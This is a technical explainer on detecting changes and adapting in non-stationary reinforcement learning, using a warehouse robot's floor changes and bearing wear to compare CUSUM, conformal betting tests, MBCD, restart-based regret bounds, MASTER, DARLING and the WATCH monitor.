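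Nine reference scores leave ten gaps, and the next score starts with a 1/10 chance of falling in each. If four of the first ten new scores fall in the top gap, its chance rises to 5/20, because the gap is probably wider than it first seemed. A gambler who bets at odds set by these updated chances plays a fair game as long as the distribution of scores hasn't changed. In nine simulated settings taken from Shaer and colleagues, this method needed 10% to 23% fewer scores to reach an 80% chance of detection.

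Tests that follow the average rank can miss a fault that makes scores more variable in both directions, as a loose wheel might. When Kuang and Xia raised the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 without changing the mean, the standard test and Shaer and colleagues' test almost never raised an alarm within 1,000 scores. A version that bets on how far each score lies from the middle of the reference data almost always raised one.

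Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference set limits every test that has to work for any distribution. With 100 reference scores and a 5% limit on false alarms, no such test can have more than a 26% chance of ever detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000, the maximum is 94%. These bounds hold even with an endless stream of new scores, because new scores show only how the robot behaves now, not how it used to behave.

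### Changes that come late

These tests take longer to detect a change that comes late, which matters because a robot may work normally for months before anything breaks. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty makes bets lose on average while nothing is wrong. A gambler who always bets the same amount therefore loses coins throughout the healthy period and has to win them back after the fault, so the delay grows in proportion to the length of that period.

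Shaer and colleagues reduce these losses by setting small bets to zero. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the typical gambler still had more than a third of a coin after 4,000 healthy scores, so these losses weren't the main cause of delay. The rule that adjusts η takes smaller steps as data accumulate, and after thousands of uneventful scores, betting was slow to resume.

Liu and colleagues instead divide the first coin among an endless line of gamblers, one for each step at which the change might come. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until that step, then starts betting, ignoring all earlier scores. The shares shrink slightly faster than 1/s, where s is the starting step, so they add up to one coin but still leave something for late starters. The gambler who starts after 4,000 healthy scores gets about 1/400,000 of a coin and has to multiply it by eight million to reach 20 coins.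 This is feasible because the holding grows exponentially once the bets start to win.

They measured the median delay for a shift of one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference scores and 100 runs for each setting:

| Test | Change at the start | After 600 healthy scores | After 4,000 healthy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing pool | 31 | 84 | 227 |
| Fixed reference set with penalty | 24 | 73 | 216 |
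| The same, with the coin divided among starting steps | 22 | 48 | 54 |

The new test's advantage was smaller for drift. When the mean rose by 0.015 standard deviations per step after 4,000 healthy scores, the new test took 88 steps to detect the change and the older fixed-reference test took 179. By step 88 the mean had moved 1.3 standard deviations. A bearing wears far more slowly than this. The theory behind the new test also covers only a change to one fixed distribution.

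With this method, the delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. The steps from t to 2t contain about t/d windows of d steps each. The chances of a false alarm across these windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a chance of about αd/t or less. If the change comes at the start of that window, prompt detection requires a substantial chance of an alarm within it, although healthy data would almost never trigger one there. That takes evidence in proportion to ln(t/(αd)), and the window supplies only d × D on average. So d has to grow with ln t, even if both distributions are known in advance.

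For a shift of one standard deviation with α = 0.05, ln(t/α)/D increases only from 24 steps for changes around step 10,000 to 43 for changes around step 100 million. The minimum that Liu and colleagues prove is at most a quarter as large, but it grows in the same way. CUSUM avoids the increase because every new gambler brings a whole coin, but those extra coins also cause it to eventually raise a false alarm.

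Memory may be a bigger obstacle. The fast version of Liu and colleagues' method used 7.8 gibibytes for 12,000 scores, and they estimate that a machine with 32 gibibytes could handle about 20,000 scores. A robot would reach that number in about 33 minutes at ten scores a second, or in about two weeks at one score a minute. The operator could then restart the test with a new coin, but the 5% limit would apply to each run, not to the robot's whole working life.

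### When an agent produces the data

All these tests assume that healthy scores are exchangeable, but a robot's scores are not. Its position a tenth of a second from now depends largely on its position now, and its actions determine where it goes next. Suppose a healthy robot spends ten seconds in a crowded crossing, where its movements are hard to predict and its p-values stay around 0.8. At ten scores a second, a gambler starting with one coin and η = 1 would reach 20 coins after 1.2 seconds.

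An experiment by Shaer and colleagues shows the problem, although they present it as a success. They generated a stream in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise, so consecutive values were correlated but the stream's average and spread never changed. Their test raised an alarm faster than two rival tests. The alarm was correct by their definition, because the hypothesis under test was that the scores are independent, but a robot's operator would call it a false alarm.

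The operator could instead use one score per delivery, which would remove most of the dependence between scores. But deliveries in the same rush hour would still resemble one another. At one delivery every two minutes, a delay of 54 scores would also last nearly two hours. The operator would need new reference data after a policy update, because the update would change the scores.

CUSUM is easier to adapt. In place of the probability of a score, the detector can use the probability of the next state given the present state and action:

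L = ln( P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a) )

where P₀ and P₁ are the environment dynamics before and after the change. Under the old dynamics, the ratio inside the logarithm averages Σ P₀ × P₁/P₀ = 1 over the possible next states, whatever s and a are. Each gambler's bet is therefore still fair, and false alarms are still at least eʰ steps apart on average. The states can depend on one another, and the agent can choose its actions freely or even change its policy as it learns. But P₀ has to be correct.

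The policy affects the delay, because D is now an average over the states and actions that the agent visits. In an earlier example, a new floor raised the chance of a long slide from 10% to 80%, but only on hard stops. D for a hard stop is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. With one false alarm per 10,000 hard stops, the robot needs about seven hard stops to detect the new floor. If one stop in a hundred is hard, detection takes about 700 stops.

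### Detecting change with learned dynamics models

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents a detector of this kind for agents that keep learning. An earlier method by da Silva and colleagues had compared the predictions of several models and added a new model when none predicted well. Hadoux and colleagues had combined that method with CUSUM. Both methods required discrete states, so they didn't suit robots with continuous positions and speeds.

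The newer method, Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), learns a separate model for each context it identifies. Each model is a group of neural networks like PEDM's, but it predicts the reward as well as the next state. MBCD can therefore detect a new goal as well as a mechanical fault, as long as the agent still receives the reward.

At each step, MBCD updates a CUSUM sum for every context k it knows:

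Wₖ ← max(0, Wₖ + ln( pₖ / p_current ))

Here pₖ is the probability that context k's model assigned to what happened, and p_current is the probability that the current model assigned to it. If the sum for a known context passes the threshold, the agent switches to the model and policy it learned for that context. Another sum tracks evidence for a context the agent has not seen before. In the simplest case, with one predicted variable, each step adds (e² − δ²)/2 to this sum, where e is the current model's error in standard deviations and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. If this sum passes the threshold, MBCD creates a new model and starts training a new policy, which begins as a copy of the old one.

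Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on a simulated two-legged cheetah that had to run at a target speed. At unannounced moments, they added a headwind, disabled a joint or reversed its motor, or changed the target speed. The sums crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change. When familiar conditions returned, the agent reused its stored policies and performed almost as well as possible. Two standard learning methods lost performance because they averaged across contexts. In a harder test after initial training, conditions changed every 25 steps. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that started with the best policies and knew about every change immediately.

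These short delays suggest that the changes were large. Alegre and colleagues used a threshold of h = 100, which in theory allows a false alarm about once in 10⁴³ steps. At that threshold, the formula gives a delay of 200 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and 20,000 steps for a shift of a tenth of that. Detecting a change within five steps takes an average of 20 units of evidence per step, equivalent to a shift of about six standard deviations in a single variable. Simulated bodies tend to move very predictably, so a disabled joint stands out. Noisier sensors on a real robot would make changes harder to detect.

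The guarantee on false alarms also doesn't fully carry over, because it requires exact knowledge of P₀ and MBCD has to estimate P₀ from data. Alegre and colleagues acknowledge this and start the sums only after a warm-up period, once the networks in a group largely agree. But the networks can agree and still be wrong. As in the example of the harmless drift, a steady prediction error half as large as the shift CUSUM is set to detect is enough to stop the sum from falling under normal conditions. To detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, a robot therefore needs a model accurate to within a twentieth of a standard deviation. The warm-up also means that a context has to last long enough for the agent to learn it.

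The proof about false alarms doesn't apply to the sum for new contexts, although a threshold of 100 leaves a wide margin. The sum's comparison distribution is set a fixed distance δ from whatever the agent has just observed, rather than predicted in advance, so the ratio doesn't average 1 under normal conditions. Lorden's result on the shortest possible delay doesn't apply either, since it assumes that the new conditions are already known.

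MBCD never identified the headwind as a separate context. The wind changed the cheetah's movements so little that the model for normal conditions also covered the headwind, and the agent lost no significant reward in the long run by using one policy for both. That is a good outcome if the agent only needs to run well, but an operator who wanted to know about the wind would have received no alarm.

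MBCD could also miss a slowly wearing bearing because it adds every new transition to the current context's data and regularly retrains that context's model on that data. If wear changes the robot's movements slowly enough, the model can adapt to it, and its errors may never grow large enough for the sum to reach 100. This is another case of test-time contamination, but here the new data contaminate a neural network instead of a pool of scores. Alegre and colleagues tested only abrupt changes, so their results don't show how slow a fault has to be to escape detection.

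## How a learner tracks a changing environment

After a detector picks up a change in the floor, the robot still has to find a policy for the new floor, and it gets less reward until it does. If conditions never settle, it has to keep learning, and some of the data it learns from will always be out of date. Theorists have worked out roughly how much reward the robot must lose this way.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

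The usual measure of the cost is *dynamic regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a policy that is best at every moment:

regret = Σ ( f*ₜ − fₜ(πₜ) ), with the sum running over steps t = 1 to T.

Here fₜ(πₜ) is the expected reward of the agent's policy at step t, and f*ₜ is the highest expected reward of any policy at that step.

Suppose the robot can reach the packing station by two routes. Route A yields an average of 0.8 points per delivery in the first half of the year and 0.4 in the second, and route B does the reverse. A robot that always takes route A averages 0.6 over the year. Always taking route B would also average 0.6, so the robot has no static regret, which is measured against the best fixed policy. Its dynamic regret is 0.2 points per delivery, because switching routes at midyear would raise the average to 0.8.

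Regret depends on how much the environment changes. The *variation budget* V is a limit on the total change over T steps. For a choice between options such as routes, it means that

Σ maxₐ | rₜ₊₁(a) − rₜ(a) | ≤ V

where rₜ(a) is the average reward of option a at step t. The midyear switch uses 0.4 of the budget, because only the largest change at each step counts. It would use the same amount if both routes drifted to their new values over a month. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, set one budget for the rewards and a second for the dynamics.

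### How far back to look

The simplest way to keep up is to average the last W observations and ignore everything older. This *sliding window* makes two kinds of error. Leaving out constants, random noise shifts the average by about 1/√W. The environment also changes by V/T per step on average, so the oldest observation in the window is out of date by about WV/T. Over T steps, the total regret is roughly

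T/√W + VW.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. They are equal when W^(3/2) = T/V, which gives

W = (T/V)^(2/3) and regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With a million deliveries and V = 1, the window should hold 10,000 observations, and each kind of error is about 0.01 per delivery. With V = 8, the window shrinks to 2,500 observations and each error rises to 0.02. The formula also covers sudden changes. After a jump of size V, the window contains some outdated data for W steps, which adds at most VW to the total error.

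A window that is too long adds more error than one that is too short. If V is really 8 and the engineers use 10,000 observations, the two errors add up to 0.09 instead of 0.04. If V is really 1 and they use 2,500, the errors add up to 0.0225 instead of 0.02.

The robot learns about a route only by taking it, so with A routes, each gets a share of the window. Cheung and colleagues show that this multiplies both the best window length and the regret by A^(1/3), and that no method can achieve lower regret, except by constant and logarithmic factors.

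Regret per step is about (V/T)^(1/3), where V is the total change in the environment over T steps, so it shrinks over time only if the average change per step does too. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) points out that if the environment changes by at least some minimum amount at every step, even the lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to T. For example, a learner controlling a robot whose bearings keep wearing at such a rate will never fully adapt to the wear.

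*Discounting* is a more gradual version of the window that multiplies the weight of each observation by a constant factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, all past observations together weigh as much as 10,000 new ones.

### Checking the options that used to be bad

Even without noise, an agent has to keep checking options it has rejected. If a blocked aisle reopens and gives a robot a better route, its usual route still earns the same reward, so the robot can't detect the change from its ordinary data.

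Suppose the robot would earn 0.5 points more per delivery by using the reopened aisle, and loses 0.5 points each time it checks the aisle and finds it blocked. If it checks once every 1,000 deliveries and the aisle never reopens, it loses 500 points to 1,000 wasted checks over a million deliveries. If the aisle does reopen, the robot takes about 1,000 deliveries to detect the change and misses out on about 500 points. Checking once every 50,000 deliveries reduces the loss from wasted checks to 10 points but raises the loss from late detection to about 25,000.

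Zhang (2026) proves in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that no policy can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor when a single hidden improvement may occur. Knowing V helps the agent decide how often to check. With noise-free rewards, there are values of V for which an agent that doesn't know V must do worse than one that does, by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4). For two routes and a million deliveries, (T/A)^(1/4) is about 27.

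### When the dynamics change as well

Averaging over a window can badly mislead an agent about its environment's dynamics. An example from Cheung and colleagues amounts to two rooms joined by two doors, exactly one of which is open at any time. The agent happens to try the first door mostly while it is shut, and later does the same with the second. In its pooled data, both doors are almost always shut, so it concludes that crossing takes a very long time, even though it could have crossed in one step at any moment by using the open door.

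Their remedy is *confidence widening*. The agent considers a wider range of possible dynamics than its data support and acts on the most favourable of them, so it keeps trying the doors. This gives regret of order V^(1/4) T^(3/4), but the engineers must know the variation budgets to set the window and the widening. A second version, BORL, does not require the budgets. It divides the run into blocks, tries different settings across them, and favours the settings that earn more reward.

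### Restarting on a schedule

An agent can also restart at fixed intervals, discarding everything it has learned. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with RestartQ-UCB, which learns the value of each action without a model of the dynamics. After each restart it gives every action the highest possible value, so it tries them all again. With V = 1 and a million steps, it restarts about 100 times, or once every 10,000 steps, leaving out factors for the size of the task. This interval matches the length of the best sliding window.

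RestartQ-UCB has regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where T is the number of time steps and V measures how much the environment changes over them. Mao and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this by more than a factor that depends on episode length. Engineers must know V to choose the restart interval. Double-Restart Q-UCB learns a suitable interval without needing V, but this adds regret of order T^(3/4).

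Restarting also discards knowledge that is still correct. After a contractor resurfaces the floor, the stopping distances the robot learned are wrong, but the shelf locations it learned are still right. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a "significant gap between theory and practice" for RestartQ-UCB and tries to exploit the structure most tasks have.

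Fixed schedules are especially wasteful when changes are rare and sudden. Wei and Luo (2021) note in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that fixed windows, discounts and restart intervals achieve regret of order L^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best, where L is the number of changes plus one and T is the number of steps. The best possible order is √(LT). With one change in a million steps, the two expressions equal about 12,600 and 1,400.

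### Restarting when something has changed

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, aims for the lower figure without knowing L or V. It wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm that also produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. While conditions stay the same, this estimate is very unlikely to be too low, and on average it gets closer to the rewards the agent receives. MASTER then works as follows:

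1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, where a round is one episode or one choice.
2. At the start of each block, it schedules one copy of the learner for the whole block. It also schedules fresh, shorter copies at random. In a block of 1,024 rounds, each stretch of 256 rounds typically gets its own copy with probability 1/2, and each stretch of four rounds with probability 1/16.
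3. In every round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses what to do and learns from the result, while the others pause.
4. When a copy finishes, Test 1 checks whether its average reward was well above the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If so, something has improved.
5. After every round, Test 2 checks whether rewards in the block have fallen well below the optimistic estimates. If so, something has become worse.
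6. If either test raises an alarm, MASTER discards everything and starts again with a block of one round.

The short copies do the checking that Zhang's result requires. An old copy has mostly stopped using the blocked aisle, but a fresh copy has no experience of the blockage, so it tries the aisle.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the task.

| Method | Regret | With T = 1,000,000 and V = 1 | Must know V? |
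|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window with widening (Cheung and colleagues) | V^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 32,000 | Yes |
| BORL (Cheung and colleagues) | V^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 32,000 | No |
| RestartQ-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Yes |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | 42,000 | No |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T | at most 11,000 | No |

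The bounds for the first two methods apply to one unbroken run, while the others apply to tasks that restart in episodes. For an unbroken run, MASTER needs either some information about the changes or a limit on how long the agent takes to get from any state to any other. Without either, its regret has an extra term of order T^(3/4).

### Does MASTER ever detect a change?

Gerogiannis and colleagues included the constants and logarithms missing from the table and found that MASTER's tests can't raise an alarm in any run of practical length. With a million rounds and the most lenient settings, Test 1 raises an alarm only if the average reward is at least 15.6 above the optimistic estimate, and Test 2 requires a shortfall of at least 5.2. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1.

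They prove that both thresholds can be reached only if the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds. At one delivery every two minutes, that would take about 4,700 years. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for a choice between two options, the minimum is 143 billion rounds. The regret bound is also uninformative for runs shorter than about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. For a million rounds, it guarantees that MASTER will lose no more than about 1.4 billion points, when the most it could lose is a million.

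Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran MASTER on simulated choices between five options, with 100,000 steps per run and 4,000 runs per setting. It never flagged a change, even when there were more than 3,000, and it performed much like an algorithm that restarted at random. Methods with a standard change-point test did better. One of them flagged an average of 8.3 changes when there were ten of moderate size. On a harder problem, where the worst option became the best by a margin of at most 0.05, it flagged an average of only 1.2 of the ten changes.

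In *DARLING*, the same researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) later questioned the proof itself. They report that Wei and Luo treat the random choices that schedule the copies as independent of when a block ends. But a block can end early because of what those copies find, so its end time depends on those choices. The researchers doubt that the proof can be easily repaired. If they are right, MASTER's bound is unproved, although it could still be true. There is no known reply from Wei and Luo.

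DARLING separates detection from learning. It runs an ordinary learner in most episodes. At regular intervals, it runs a *probing episode*, in which the agent chooses actions at random, and uses the results only to test whether the rewards or dynamics have changed. When the test detects a change, DARLING resets the learner and the test data. In tasks with a finite number of states and actions, its regret under sudden changes matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It also earned the most reward in every setting on ten simulated benchmarks, including tests with drift.

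Its proof assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart to detect one at a time. The experiments gave good results despite violating these assumptions in almost every case, but the guarantee holds only when they are met. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) studies learning without this spacing, where a learner can miss a change entirely. Random actions would also be hard to justify in a warehouse, since a robot that chooses at random between braking and accelerating is dangerous even if it does so in only one delivery in a thousand.

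### Stored policies and forecasts

An agent that stores its policies, as MBCD does, can reuse an old policy when old conditions return instead of relearning it. Alegre and colleagues define regret for such an agent as the reward it loses between when the environment changes and when it switches policy. MBCD also did better than methods trained in advance for a known range of contexts, particularly when the new contexts were unlike those used in training.

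For wear, forecasting is more useful than stored policies. If a bearing's play grows by 0.01 millimetres a month, the average of the last 12 monthly readings is 0.055 millimetres too low, because it matches the play five and a half months ago. Fitting a straight line to the same readings and using its value at the latest month removes this lag, but nearly doubles the error from measurement noise. The agent can also extend the line to predict next month's play and prepare for it. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* applies this idea to policies by fitting a curve to estimates of how well a policy would have performed in the past, and searching for the policy with the best forecast performance.

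Forecasts fail when the pattern they are based on changes. If a mechanic replaces a worn bearing, a trend line fitted to the old bearing's measurements will still predict increasing play.

### Adapting through context with frozen weights

A policy with frozen weights can still adapt, as Sodhani and colleagues' does, if its input includes a record of recent events. Run and Ding write such a policy as

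π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ), with θ fixed.

Here oₜ is the current observation, θ are the network's weights, and Cₜ is the context, the text or data supplied to the model. The context can include past actions and rewards, demonstrations, summaries or notes retrieved from storage. Large sequence models and agents built on language models often adapt this way. For example, an agent that dispatches robots might read in its log that aisle four was blocked this morning and send the next robot through aisle five.

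*Algorithm distillation* trains a sequence model on the complete learning histories of another algorithm. By learning to continue these histories, the model learns to improve during a run as that algorithm did. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can reproduce MASTER's operations, including both tests. However, any guarantee the transformer inherits from MASTER depends on the disputed proof.

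When conditions change, old context can become misleading. In the earlier example, a long slide happens on 10% of hard stops on the old floor and 80% on the new one. A sequence model trained only on runs in which the floor never changed would learn to give every stop in its context equal weight, since all of them described the same floor. If the context holds 100 typical stops on the old floor, the robot needs about 86 stops on the new floor before its model assigns the two floors equal probability, compared with two or three if the context were empty.

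Clearing the context after every delivery would also throw away useful evidence. It is better to train the model on runs in which conditions change. If it learns that the floor changes about once in 1,000 stops, it always assigns some probability to a change, and about five stops on a new floor are enough to switch its estimate.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues' RoboSumo experiment, which Run and Ding cite, shows how quickly context can become outdated. The opponent moved to a later version after every three episodes. If an agent's context held the last 12 episodes, nine would be about versions it no longer faced. The agent could still use those nine to infer how the opponent was improving, but only if it didn't treat them as describing the current version.

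Retrieval can make the problem worse, because many agents store far more notes than fit in the context and retrieve those that look most similar to the current situation or record the highest reward. If aisle four used to be the fastest route, the highest-reward notes will all be for that route, even after a wall has closed it. Run and Ding argue that an agent should judge whether a record is still valid, and that researchers should test agents with deliberately outdated context. Average reward isn't enough for these tests, because failures after a change may barely lower it. In a run of 10,000 hard stops with one change of floor, 86 bad stops are less than 1% of the total.

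### What regret leaves out

Dynamic regret has the same weakness, because it adds up losses regardless of how they are distributed. A robot that loses 0.01 points on each of a million deliveries has a regret of 10,000. So does a robot that makes 990,000 perfect deliveries and loses a full point on each of the other 10,000. If the reward for each delivery lies between 0 and 1, a collision that injures someone can add at most one point to that delivery's regret, the same limit as for a crushed crate.

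Giving collisions a much larger penalty doesn't solve this. The bounds require rewards in a limited range, so if a collision loses 1 point and must count 10,000 times as much as a late delivery, the penalty for a late delivery has to shrink to 0.0001 points. An average regret of 0.01 per delivery, which looked good before, would now allow a collision every 100 deliveries.

The theory also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cheung and colleagues require that every state be reachable from every other, which isn't true if a robot drives off a loading dock and can't get back up. DARLING's proof makes the stronger assumption that random actions regularly visit every state, including the bottom of the dock if that is one of the states.

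In one of Balloch's simulated worlds, lava that used to be safe becomes harmful, and the agent can discover this only by stepping on it. Balloch measures how quickly agents recover and how well they perform afterwards. In another comparison, he averages recovery speed only over runs in which the agent learned both the old and new tasks, so an agent that never recovered doesn't lower the average.

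Regret can also stay low while a machine deteriorates, because it is measured against the best policy for the conditions at the time. If a failing wheel limits even the best policy to 0.30 points per delivery, a robot that earns 0.29 has a regret of 0.01 per delivery, although it may need to be taken out of service.

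## Whether to adapt or to raise an alarm

Regret can stay low while a wheel fails, so the operator needs a separate monitor to report the failure. But if that monitor updates its definition of normal to include a new floor, the definition may come to include the failing wheel too.

### How a baseline absorbs a fault

A simple updating monitor keeps a *baseline* b, which is a running estimate of the normal reading. It scores each new reading x by its distance from the baseline, then moves the baseline part of the way towards the reading:

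b ← b + a (x − b)

The step size a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reading is the motor current that the robot needs to hold a steady speed, and a wearing bearing raises it by d at every step. Each step adds d to the gap between the current and the baseline, and each update removes a fraction a of the gap. The gap therefore settles at

lag = d / a.

If d is 0.001 standard deviations of the random noise and a = 0.1, the lag is 0.01 standard deviations, too small to detect in the noise. After 5,000 steps the current has risen by five standard deviations, and the monitor still scores it as normal. With a = 0.0001, the lag at that point is about 3.9 standard deviations and still growing.

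The slow baseline is a nuisance after a harmless jump, such as one caused by a new floor, because it takes so long to catch up. The gap left by a jump halves about every seven steps with a = 0.1, but takes nearly 7,000 steps to halve with a = 0.0001, which is almost five days at one check a minute.

A fast baseline can also hide a sudden fault from a detector that adds up evidence. With a fixed baseline, the earlier CUSUM detector, which subtracts 0.5 from each score, takes about 18 steps to reach its threshold of 9.2 after a jump of one standard deviation. With the fast baseline, the same jump adds 0.5 to the sum, then 0.4, then 0.31. The additions turn negative after seven steps, so the sum typically peaks at about 1.7, well below the threshold.

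In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in classifiers that keep learning. They ran a CUSUM detector on the errors of an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from each labelled example and replaces outdated trees. At a moderate threshold, the detector detected none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, but 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points. It detected only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest recovered fastest from the largest changes.

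### A threshold that keeps the alarm rate constant

Some monitors update the threshold instead of the baseline. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule for doing this, which aims to raise an alarm on a fixed share α of checks. Each alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and each check without an alarm lowers it by ηα, where η sets the speed of adjustment.

Over any period, the threshold therefore rises by η times the number of alarms in excess of the target number. If a fault lifts every score by δ, the threshold must also rise by δ before the alarm rate returns to α, which takes δ/η extra alarms. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a fault that lifts scores by two standard deviations causes 40 extra alarms in total, whether it lasts a day or a year.

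A fault that grows by c per step adds c/η to the alarm rate for as long as it grows. If c is 0.0005, the rate is 11% instead of 10%, however large the fault has become. In one of Atarmla's simulations, the recent alarm rate never rose above 14% during a slow fault that reached eight standard deviations, but it reached 26% after a sudden fault half that size.

The operator can therefore infer from an alarm rate of exactly 10% that the update rule works, but can infer nothing about the bearing. Small departures from 10% are more informative than they look. Atarmla calculates that, over 800 checks in healthy conditions, the rate varies by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if the alarms were independent. In all 40 runs, a test that used the 0.4-point figure detected a drift that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, while a test that used the 1.1-point figure missed it. Neither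 test raised a false alarm.

### When no rule can tell the difference

Better statistics help only if the fault and the harmless change produce different data. Suppose cold weather thickens the robot's grease and raises the motor current by 0.001 per step, and a failing bearing would raise it by the same amount with the same noise. Any rule based only on the current, even one that uses a larger neural network or a longer record, then has the same chance of raising an alarm in both cases. If the operator limits false alarms in cold weather to 5%, the alarm will sound for at most 5% of failing bearings.

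Atarmla extends the argument to whole classes of drift. Suppose the monitor must tolerate any harmless drift of up to v per step, in either direction. A fault that moves the readings by up to v per step can then pass for harmless drift. A fault of up to 2v per step can also stay hidden if harmless drift partly cancels it. For example, if v is 0.001, a failing bearing might raise the current by 0.002 per step while warmer weather lowers it by 0.001, leaving a net rise of 0.001 that the monitor must tolerate. A fault can reach any final size undetected if it grows slowly enough.

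This is a worst case. If the operator knows that the weather isn't getting warmer, the cancelling drift is impossible and the monitor can report the faster fault. Thick grease and a failing bearing probably also differ in some other way, such as vibration, so a vibration sensor might distinguish them when current readings don't.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) exposed reinforcement learning agents to gradual drift and tested whether monitors could detect it from errors in predicting what happens next. It found a sharp threshold between drifts the monitors missed and those they detected. Periodic drift left no usable trace in the prediction errors. In fragile environments, the agent failed before any monitor raised an alarm.

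### Information from outside the data

Breaking the tie requires information that isn't in the monitored readings. A mechanic could tell wear from cold grease by measuring the bearing's play, but the robot is out of service during the inspection. If inspections are monthly, a fault also goes undiagnosed for two weeks on average. In machine-learning terms, such measurements are labels that arrive late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses late labels to explain alarms about a classifier's falling accuracy. It calculates how much of the fall comes from a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and how much from a changed mix of classes. The method can't report a change that doesn't affect the accuracy score.

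Monitoring the reward takes fewer resources, if the robot still receives one. However, a robot that pushes its motors harder may keep delivering on time until a wheel seizes, so the reward can fall too late to give a useful warning.

A physical limit, such as the 0.5 millimetres of play at which a bearing is replaced, doesn't depend on the robot's recent experience, so drift can't change it. Somebody has to know the limit and pay for a way to measure the play. Checking against the limit also misses faults that occur while the play is still below it, such as a new bearing wearing too fast.

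People often know things that no sensor records. A warehouse manager, for example, might know that a contractor resurfaced the floor on Saturday. But using this knowledge takes the manager's time, and the manager may wrongly blame the floor for a bearing that failed the same weekend.

Other robots can easily supply some of the missing information. If the motor current rises in all 50 robots on Monday morning, the cause is probably the floor, but if it rises in only one, the cause is probably that robot. This comparison fails for faults that the robots share, such as bearings from the same batch that all wear out too fast.

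### WATCH: adapting to some shifts and reporting others

Prinster and colleagues built WATCH to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm about harmful ones. It monitors a model that predicts a label from an input, and it needs the true label after each prediction. A warehouse version might predict the robot's stopping distance from its speed, load and aisle. The label would be the actual stopping distance, and the score would be the size of the prediction error.

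WATCH uses conformal p-values and betting, like the tests described earlier, but it gives the reference scores unequal weights. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reference stops took place in wide aisles and 100 in narrow ones, where errors tend to be larger. The operator then moves popular goods, and half of all stops now take place in narrow aisles. WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become:

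w(x) = (frequency of x now) / (frequency of x in the reference data)

A narrow-aisle stop gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a wide-aisle stop gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Suppose a new error is larger than all the reference errors except 50 from narrow aisles. Only 5% of the reference errors are larger, so the new error looks unusual without weights. Weighting raises that share to 50 × 5 / 1,000 = 25%, which makes the error look ordinary.

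A separate martingale monitors only the inputs, and the weighting starts when it detects a shift. Comparing the two martingales suggests a cause:

- If only the input martingale detects a change, the inputs have shifted in a way that the weights can handle, and WATCH raises no alarm.
- If both detect a change, the new inputs are probably too unlike the reference data for reweighting to work.
- If only the main martingale detects a change, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed, as it would on a resurfaced floor.

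Prinster and colleagues tested a mild input shift on a medical spending dataset. After the shift, the model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was needed. On average over 200 runs, an unweighted martingale raised one anyway, while WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised none. In an image test, they brightened some of the pictures at three levels of severity. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm even at the mildest level, while WATCH raised one only at the most severe.

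Another test changed the relationship between inputs and labels in three datasets, with a 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm. WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change. An earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the rate of prediction failures, took 537, 603 and 803. The unweighted martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the weights, which reduced unnecessary alarms, did not slow detection.

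In the warehouse, WATCH would solve the problem of the busy narrow aisle but not that of the grease and the bearing. It would raise an alarm about either of these, because both change the stopping distance or current for a given input. WATCH treats every such change as harmful and every input shift it can reweight as benign. But more trips down a narrow aisle could still endanger people there, even if the model predicts the robot's movements perfectly.

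The false-alarm guarantee also requires that the estimated weights be correct and that no observation depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on the values themselves. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition after finding an error in the original proof. As with the earlier tests, the dependence between a robot's successive readings breaks this condition.

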